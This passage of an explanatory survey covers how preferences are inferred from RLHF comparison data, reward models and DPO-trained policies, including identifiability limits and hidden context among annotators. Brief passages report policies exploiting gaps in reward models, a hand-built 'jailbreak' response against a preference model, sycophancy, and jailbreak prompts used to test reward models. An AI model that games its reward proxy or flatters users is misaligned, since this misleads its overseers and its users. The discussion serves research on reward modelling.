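# Inferring the preferences encoded in datasets and trained models: methods and limits

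## Preference data, reward models and what "implicit preference" can mean

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. To turn the model into an assistant, developers usually add a stage of training on comparisons, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two answers to the same request and says which is better, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable. The person often does not have to say why, so the standard they applied appears only in the pattern of their choices. A model trained on thousands of these choices can learn anything that predicts them, including things nobody meant to teach. An implicit preference, in the broadest sense, is a leaning of this kind that nobody wrote down.

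### From one choice to a trained model

Each example in a preference dataset is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label saying which one was chosen. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a dataset as the product of three steps. Someone writes a prompt, one or more language models produce the responses, and someone supplies the label. Each step limits what can be learned from the data. For instance, if both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will reveal a preference about formality.

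Methods for collecting preference data vary considerably. On Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government, visitors type a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for one or declaring a tie. In PRISM, a research dataset from late 2023, participants rated answers from up to four models on a scale of 1 to 100, and researchers can convert the ratings into pairwise comparisons. The person who makes the choice is called the annotator, though some datasets have no human annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, contrasts hh-rlhf, an early dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue labeled by humans, with UltraFeedback, where an AI model supplied the judgments at lower cost.

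Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A gives five steps as a numbered list with the key words in bold. Response B gives much the same advice in a paragraph. The annotator picks A. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses and the label, but not whether the annotator picked A because of the list, the bold type or one slightly better tip.

The next step is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, the base model, by adding a layer that outputs one number. To connect scores with choices they rely on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

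P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A's score minus B's score is the log-odds of choosing A over B. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

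−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With the scores above, the carpet pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.31 and the correction to the model would have been larger. Each correction raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Because one network produces all the scores, a correction that raises A's score also tends to raise the scores of similar responses, such as numbered lists about tax returns. A single choice about a carpet can therefore contribute to the model scoring lists higher in general.

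Finally the reward model trains the policy, the language model that produces responses for users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

average r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging a price. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it learned, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

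### Direct preference optimisation and the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It is far too expensive to compute, and for a while this made the solution look useless in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging, however, gives the reward in terms of the policy:

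r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x), with c(x) = β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

−log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)]).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs with this loss, without fitting a reward model or generating text during training.

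The score in the rearranged formula is the implicit reward. It measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference. Suppose β = 0.1 and DPO has raised the log-probability of response A by 6 and lowered that of B by 4. The log-ratios then differ by 10 and the implicit rewards by 1, so the policy, read as a reward model, predicts that annotators choose A 73% of the time.

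Because c(x) is unknown, implicit rewards can rank answers to the same prompt but cannot compare answers to different prompts, such as one about carpets and one about tax. Papers also differ in whether they include β. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) scores a DPO-trained model by the log-ratio without β. This doesn't affect the ranking of answers to a prompt, but it changes the scale. In the carpet example, the difference would be 10 instead of 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give a probability of 0.99995. From here on, "implicit reward" means the version with β, which *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) also uses.

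The formula also applies to policies that DPO did not produce. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) expressed the difference between two separately developed families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, as an implicit reward. So one can compute an implicit reward for almost any two models. It describes how they differ, but does not by itself establish that either model aims at anything.

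### Whose preference?

A sentence such as "the model prefers formatted answers" can refer to what annotators care about, what the labels in a dataset reward, what a reward model scores highly, or what a policy regularly produces. All four differ in the case of formatting and length, the best-studied example.

The most direct evidence on annotators comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It uses data from PRISM, whose participants first said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated responses. The survey never asked about length or layout. Yet among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints,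 so they may use length as a cue for the qualities they named. People who prioritised an attribute also favoured models that other participants judged strong on it, but simple text measures of the same attributes, such as counts of cautionary phrases for safety, showed no reliable link with stated priorities. These annotators may well care about informativeness, even though their ratings partly favour longer answers.

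The labels of a dataset can show a clear pattern whatever its cause. In votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, with length held constant. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA and found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. Because this second figure measures odds rather than win rate, it means a rise from a 50% chance of winning to only about 54%. The French estimate also roughly halved, to 11%, once the model accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, because these properties tend to occur together. Zilinskas and colleagues decline to call the pattern a bias, since a well-presented answer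 may also be a better one.

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models by removing a format, such as bold text, from responses and comparing the scores with and without it. A model with no preference for the format would pick the formatted version about half the time. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a widely used reward model, picked the version with bold text in 95.5% of cases. A second experiment shows that a small part of the data can produce such a preference. After the researchers deleted every training example that contained a list, the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added a small batch of pairs in which the list always won. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, so someone reading a random sample would probably not have noticed them, but the figure rose to 77.5%.

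A reward model may also have biases that did not come from its preference data. Zhang and colleagues removed every bold example and still measured a 57.5% win rate for bold text. This is weak evidence on its own, since with 200 test pairs it is only about two standard errors above an even split, but the base model is a plausible source of the bias. A reward model can also have good overall accuracy and still be biased toward a style. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, includes plainer and more elaborate versions of correct and incorrect answers. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model that relies on length or Markdown (the markup that produces bold type and lists) does well when the correct answer is the more elaborate one and poorly when it is the plainer one.

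A policy's behaviour can differ from the preferences in its training labels. Ferrara and colleagues worked with MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, in which the labels favoured Markdown and greater length almost equally, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99, or about 73% of the pairs that differed on the attribute. After they trained a small model with DPO, its answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words). The share with Markdown, adjusted for length, went from 0.58 to 0.62, a change smaller than the uncertainty of the measurement. However, the policy's implicit reward predicted the annotators' labels better on pairs that differed in Markdown than on pairs that did not, which suggests that the model had learned the Markdown preference even though it had little effect on the model's answers.

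Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO made a Llama model use more bold text and more lists, even when the reward model that labelled the training pairs had learned from data with no bold text or lists. They used pairs of answers that the policy had just written, while Ferrara and colleagues used a fixed collection of pairs. This may explain some of the disagreement, though the models and datasets also differed.

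### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

Inferring preferences from any of these objects requires turning text into features, which are numerical properties of a response or of the difference between two responses. The simplest features are counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by the number of double asterisks, and enthusiasm in the style of "Sure!" by the number of exclamation marks. Counting works for properties that someone thought to count and that show up as specific characters or words, but it does poorly with evasiveness or warmth.

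A text embedding covers some of the rest. It is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a neural network computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen and colleagues measured how relevant a response was by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Movva and colleagues subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A to get a list of numbers that represents how the two differ. But no single number in these lists means anything to a human reader. Embeddings also don't capture everything. Movva and colleagues think they are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct, which is partly why they removed mathematics and coding questions from their data.

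A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list in a form that people can read. An encoder converts the original vector v into a set of feature values z, and a decoder tries to rebuild v from z alone. A common training loss is

‖v − v̂‖² + α · (sum of the absolute values of z),

where v̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most values in z to zero, so that the network has to describe each input with a few active features. Movva and colleagues instead fix the number directly: 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. To name a feature, they show a language model five pairs in which its value is high and ask what distinguishes the responses. The same technique works on the internal activations of a reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) contains a feature that responds to the asterisks around bold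 text, in passages as different as a property advertisement and a notice about a payment app. The name that a language model gave it was "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". That describes the passages reasonably well and misses the asterisks, a good reason to treat such names as guesses until someone has tested them.

### Why anyone wants to read preferences

One reason to infer the preferences in a dataset is to check the data before training on it. The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena was against refusals. Responses that declined the request won 31 percentage points less often, and voters often chose toxic content instead. Annotators for hh-rlhf, by contrast, disfavoured answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and may train on contradictory preferences without knowing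 it.

Inferring preferences can also help explain behaviour that someone has already noticed. If an assistant answers everything in bullet points, the cause might be the labels, the reward model or the model before preference training, and each would need a different fix. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the Llama model already favoured bold text and lists before DPO increased its use of them. Inferred preferences can also help explain rankings. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted Compar:IA's votes for formatting, one Mistral model fell from third place to twenty-fourth.

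The concern closest to AI safety is unintended incentives. Surveys such as *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describe the reward model as a proxy for human judgment or for the designer's aims. A policy in training will exploit any difference between the proxy and what it stands for. The LessWrong post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes the goal as verifying that a reward model rewards helpfulness and honesty, and does not reward deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its researchers identified which features affected the score and used them to write a "jailbreak" response by hand. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses automatically, without first identifying the features.

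## What a set of choices can and cannot determine

Different sets of preferences can produce the same choices, so even a dataset of millions of choices can leave some questions about the underlying preferences open. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if an unlimited supply of the data would leave only one possible value for it. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of an identifiable quantity more precise, but it cannot determine a quantity that is not identifiable.

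### Offsets, constant traits and traits that vary together

Any term c(x) in the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses, as in the derivation of DPO. Two reward models that differ only by such an offset therefore predict the same choices, and no number of comparisons could show which is right. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent and prove that they lead to the same best policy. In the formula for that policy, the offset multiplies both the weight of every response to the prompt and the sum Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the probabilities don't change.

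The offset is therefore harmless in training, but it can mislead someone who reads the scores. The highest-scoring responses in a dataset might rank high mostly because their prompts have large offsets. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, similarly notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, nothing in the data determines how a poem's score relates to a recipe's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two usual ways to handle this problem, imposing a normalisation or interpreting only the rankings. A normalisation, such as making the scores for each prompt average zero, is a convention and adds no information.

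A set of choices also cannot determine preferences about a trait that never differs within a pair, such as formality in the earlier example. If a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, the trait's weight multiplies a difference of zero in every pair, so any weight fits the data. The reward model will still score an unusually informal answer, but how the informality affects that score will depend on the base model and on how the network generalises. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude that when a reward learned in one environment is used in another with very different situations, the learned reward depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

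A trait can also vary in every pair and still be impossible to read, if another trait always varies with it. Suppose that in every pair one response is formatted and long while the other is plain and short, and that the formatted response wins 75% of the time. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10. With w_F as the weight on formatting and w_L as the weight on length, the data provide one equation:

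w_F + w_L = 1.10.

Annotators who care only about formatting (a weight of 1.10 on formatting and 0 on length), annotators who care only about length (0 and 1.10), and annotators who love formatting and dislike length (3.00 and −1.90) all fit the data perfectly. Given two responses of equal length, these groups would choose the formatted one 75%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

If the dataset also includes pairs that differ only in formatting, and the formatted response wins 60% of them, then w_F = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and w_L = 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69. The model now also predicts that the longer of two equally formatted responses wins 67% of the time.

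The calculation assumes that the two effects simply add. If annotators like headings in a long answer but find them silly in a short one, the 60% figure depends on the length of the responses in the new pairs. The calculation also requires enough of these pairs to estimate formatting's weight precisely. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for that weight runs from 0.01 to 0.81, so length's weight could be anywhere between 0.29 and 1.09 even if the 75% figure were exact. With 1,000 pairs, the interval for formatting narrows to 0.28 to 0.53.

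Traits in real datasets are usually correlated, but not perfectly, so a regression can partly separate their effects, as Zilinskas and colleagues did with the French votes. But a regression can only adjust for measured traits. If formatted answers also tend to be more carefully written and nobody measured care, the weight for formatting will include the effect of care.

These problems have the same geometry. If each pair is written as a list of feature differences, the formatted-and-long pairs are all (1, 1). They measure the combined effect of the two traits, but not the effect of exchanging length for formatting, which is the direction (1, −1). The added pairs are (1, 0), and together the two kinds of pairs cover every direction. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) restricts its analysis to the "identifiable subspace", the directions that the compared pairs span. Prompt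 offsets and constant traits lie outside it because the two responses in a pair share them.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for an application if all the rewards that would have produced the same data also lead to the same result in that application. Data often meet this condition when the purpose is to train a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the data only partly identify the reward. Saying what annotators value requires the reward itself, or at least the relevant weights, so data meet the condition less often for that purpose.

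### Recovering the size of a preference

A single choice shows which response the annotator preferred but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about the strength of preferences, in a formal setting where annotators compare stretches of behaviour by their total reward. If annotators never make mistakes, the comparisons leave at least the overall scale of the rewards undetermined. In some environments, the rewards could be changed in any way that preserves their order and zero point, and the comparisons would stay the same. If annotators make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, comparisons of all possible stretches determine the reward of every possible step.

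A fallible annotator is more informative than a perfect one because the error rate depends on the size of the gap between the two responses. A response that wins 73% of the time is ahead by a gap of 1 and a response that wins 95% of the time by a gap of 3, whereas a perfect annotator would choose the better response every time in both cases. But the inference is only as accurate as the assumed relation between gaps and errors, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of error do not reveal the size of the gap. Their result also assumes that annotators judge each pair many times. In a dataset with one label per pair, the reward model has to estimate win rates from similar pairs.

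Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a specific reason to doubt that relation. Annotators have limited time, and some differences are harder to notice than others. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

d + a · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, a is the attention that the pair receives, and d is a default, such as a habit of choosing a familiar layout. Take d = 0. If a = 1 and Δ = 0.2, A wins 55% of the time. If a = 0.1 and Δ = 2, A also wins 55% of the time. In the first case the responses are about equally good, while in the second B has a serious flaw that most annotators missed. Xing calls these comparisons hard because close and hard because hidden, and proves that choices alone cannot in general separate value, attention and defaults.

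The Bradley–Terry model treats both a slight difference between responses and one that labelers often miss as a small difference in value. This is a particular concern for safety because labelers often miss what is wrong with a fluent but subtly misleading answer. Collecting more labels helps only slowly, because the number needed to establish which response is better grows as 1/(a²Δ²), where a is the labelers' attention and Δ is the difference in value. A tenth of the attention therefore requires about a hundred times as many labels.

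### Preferences and errors of reasoning

Inattention is only one way in which people's choices depart from what they value. An ambitious researcher might try to assume nothing about these departures and infer both the preferences and the errors from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible. They describe a person as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and slip. Together these produce the person's behaviour, or policy:

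p(R) = π.

An observer who knows a person's policy π completely must still infer two unknowns from it: the person's reward and the planner that turns that reward into behaviour. Any reward is compatible with π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because such a planner exists for any amount of behaviour.

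Such a planner is absurd, but preferring simple explanations does not exclude every absurd explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Since running any correct planner on its reward gives π, no explanation can be much shorter than a description of π itself. Several absurd explanations come close to this minimum, needing only a few more lines than π. One is a person who wants nothing and follows π by reflex. Another is a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to take whatever action π prescribes at each moment.

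A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay. The effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that details like these make the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. Their measure also depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

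A related result does not need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation and have the planner reverse it back, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. So the votes for formatted answers fit annotators who like formatting and usually choose what they like as well as they fit annotators who dislike formatting and usually choose what they dislike.

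The second story about annotators is implausible, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim otherwise. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational that do not come from observation alone. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose the better response more often than the worse one. This rules out annotators who choose what they dislike, but it doesn't determine whether PRISM participants rated longer answers higher because they wanted length or because they mistook it for substance.

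Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, discuss how the same difficulty arises in deployed systems. They define an inversion problem as one where the goal concerns a mental state that the data do not measure, so it must be inferred from behaviour. Their example is a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders ever larger bags. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner is worse off. More data would improve the predictions further but would not show that the owner regrets eating the Doritos. Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return is useless without the physics that converts it into a distance.

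Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an audit of Facebook. Its Feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower for users in the United States, and posts by friends of a different religion lower for users in India, even though users said in a survey that they valued those posts as much as posts by friends from their own group. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show this pattern. They attribute the difference to automatic behaviour, because people scroll through posts quickly but choose friends with more thought. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias. The comparison relies on survey answers, and some users may have been reluctant to admit a preference for their own group. Still, quick votes on a comparison site are probably more like scrolling than like choosing friends.

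However, not every surprising choice should be treated as an error. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-standing difficulty in behavioural economics, which is that people make mistakes even on consequential decisions and also differ in their preferences. A preference dataset that pools many annotators contains both mistakes and real differences in preference.

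### Many annotators and one score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and momentary lapses. Because the reward model gives each response a single score, it has to combine these influences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when a dataset compares all pairs of responses equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against all the others.

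Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Everyone chooses according to their own ranking, which gives these win rates:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, although most people prefer A to B. With C's score set to zero, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. Anyone who used this reward model to find out whether most people prefer A or B would get the wrong answer.

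B scores higher than A because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted wins for each response match the wins in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of the win totals. A beats both other responses head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the possibility of not selecting such an option among the known failures of Borda count. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored higher than B, so the reward model's ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the dataset includes.

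B may nevertheless be the better choice, because 40% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Which is better on average depends on how strongly people feel, which their choices do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants that learns from mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average benefit is then 3.2 points. If the 20% gained only 1 point each, the average would be −0.6, but the labels would be identical. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, however many there are. Recovering it is possible in the special case where hidden context shifts the value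 of every response in the same random way.

The ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best response and C the worst, and C's flaw stands out next to B but is easy to miss next to A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. A's win rates sum to 1.10 and B's to 1.20 (0.45 + 0.75), so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Xing constructs a similar case from differences in attention alone.

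In a case like this, the data show that no single set of scores explains all the choices. If one did, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to those of A over C. They add up to 0.20 + 1.10 = 1.30, which would mean a 79% win rate for A over C instead of 55%. Xing applied a general version of this test to human votes on pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and found inconsistencies larger than sampling noise would produce. This is evidence against a single score, but not specifically for limited attention, because disagreement between annotators can produce the same pattern. Passing the test would not prove that the scores measure value, because a consistent liking for a familiar format also fits a single score, and the reward model learns it as part of that score.

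A more capable reward model does not necessarily fix the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, 2026) splits the model's excess loss into two parts, one due to features that do not distinguish between responses and the other due to preferences that no single score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but increase the second, because they expose inconsistencies that coarser features hid.

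Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of hidden context in real data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of hh-rlhf and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, and the combined model was given no information about which standard each label reflected. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%.

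Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The method can therefore detect that something is missing, but not what. Using a cautious score from the low end of the range also reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the best version, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points compared with the ordinary combined model.

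Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A in the example above pretended to rank B last, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. The dataset would then suggest that most people prefer C to B, although nobody does. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out the incentive but do not test whether annotators act on it.

### Assumptions, richer feedback and better pairs

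The easiest way to narrow the range of possible preferences is to assume more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions assumptions about how people choose and about what stays the same across settings. Some assumptions are testable, such as the existence of a single consistent score. Others, such as that people usually choose what they like, can't be tested with choices alone, so a researcher has to defend them on other grounds.

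Another way is to collect more than choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that gives each response an average score and a spread. Pairwise choices cannot determine these, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number, or adding the same number to every average, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proves that adding judgments against two absolute thresholds is enough to determine both. For example, annotators might also say whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. This would also make scores comparable across prompts, provided that annotators apply the thresholds consistently.

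*ResponseRank* uses information about preference strength to get better estimates from limited data, though its scores still have an arbitrary offset. Xing found that response times in a dataset of perceptual judgments, unlike single labels, carried information about the size of the difference. Response times would be harder to use with text, because long answers take longer to read whatever their quality.

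Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing quick behaviour with more deliberate behaviour and running small surveys to learn how the two relate. A partial correction can still be useful. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on search results partly because they are near the top, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for this. Skalse and colleagues add that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity only if each resolves something the other leaves open. Most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same environment.

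Better pairs are the most direct solution for constant traits and for traits that vary together. In the formatting example, a modest number of pairs that varied one trait separated the two weights, which no number of additional pairs of the original kind could have done. Better pairs do much less to prevent errors of judgment, because an annotator who mistakes length for substance will probably do so even when only length differs.

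## Measuring a trait named in advance, by labels and by edits

The simplest way to test whether a dataset or a reward model favours a trait is to name the trait first, label every response for it, and check whether responses with the trait win more often or score higher. A more demanding way is to change the trait in a response and see whether the score changes. The two methods can produce different results for the same reward model.

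### Labelling a dataset for values

Some early work used only labels. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which human values appear in three training datasets, hh-rlhf, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM. To list the values, they searched nine journals in ethics, philosophy and science studies for the phrase "human value", assigned a value to each paper they kept, and grouped these values into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from hh-rlhf. On 200 examples that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on all of hh-rlhf and on the other two datasets.

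Most of the hand-labelled examples fell into two categories about information. "Information seeking" (37%) covers requests with an immediate practical use, such as where to get a flu vaccine, and "wisdom and knowledge" (31%) covers questions that people ask in order to understand something. Justice and rights came last with 3%. The classifier labelled 78% of WebGPT Comparisons and 67% of the Alpaca data as wisdom and knowledge, and less than 0.2% of each as justice and rights. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will be worse at handling situations that call for empathy or fairness.

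These shares describe what the datasets contain, not what annotators preferred. Obi and colleagues compared chosen with rejected responses only in hh-rlhf, where the shares are almost identical. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of chosen entries and 33.71% of rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. One likely reason is that the two entries in an hh-rlhf pair share everything before the last reply. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each entry, so in a long conversation it may never have reached that reply.

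The labels also seem to follow the user's request more than the response. In one exchange from the civility and tolerance category, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen response went along with the request by suggesting a new definition of "woman". Obi and colleagues cite it as unethical content that annotators chose anyway. So counting values can show that a dataset rarely covers a subject, which limits what its choices can show about that subject, but it doesn't show which way the choices went.

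### Regressing scores on labels

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, connected labels with scores. They also used hh-rlhf, with 160,800 pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo label every entry for 19 traits. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target features", which the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression of the form

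r(x,y) = α(x) + β₁t₁(y) + … + β₁₉t₁₉(y) + error,

where each t is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it does not. The term α(x) absorbs the offset of the prompt, so the coefficients reflect differences between the two responses in a pair. They call a trait's coefficient its feature imprint. Before fitting, they removed any trait for which the other traits explained more than 80% of the variation, since the regression could not have separated its effect from theirs.

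They applied this to two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model learned from three datasets and the later one from those three plus hh-rlhf, so a change in a feature imprint suggests the effect of adding hh-rlhf. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while eloquence's fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of preferring a harmless response to an otherwise equal harmful one would be 30% for the earlier model and 89% for the later one.

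A second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. It fell from 43% to 26% with training on hh-rlhf, although 8% of all pairs went from being ranked correctly to incorrectly. Despite the measure's name, some of the 26% is probably noise in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73% of the pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. In the rest, its labels matched the annotators' choices on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. Revel and colleagues infer that the reward model and the labelling model share a notion of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. Alternatively, many of the annotators' choices on the incorrectly ranked pairs may have been careless or close to arbitrary.

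For a third measure, alignment robustness, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone, relabelled them, and checked which label changes were associated with new errors by the reward model. The reward model's accuracy dropped from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error were 13% higher when the chosen response had become less positive, and 12% higher when the rejected one had become more positive. These effects are small, since 13% higher odds would turn a 10% chance of error into about 11%. The rewriting could change several traits at once, so this measure still relies on a regression to separate their effects.

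### Why a coefficient is a correlation

A feature imprint includes the effects of any unlabelled traits that tend to accompany the labelled one, so an imprint of 2.09 for harmlessness does not mean that making a harmful response harmless would raise its score by 2.09. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of test data in which negative texts contain more typos than positive ones. If the reward model penalised typos and ignored sentiment, a comparison of average scores could still show a large effect of sentiment.

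Showing that a trait improves predictions also doesn't establish that annotators care about it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models for hh-rlhf four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best of these models reached 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while none of the models given only the text reached 0.74.

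With a reward model, researchers can avoid relying on correlations because they can score any text they like, including one written for the purpose. They can change one trait in a response and compare the two scores, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text. This is interventional evidence, and what it estimates is the average treatment effect:

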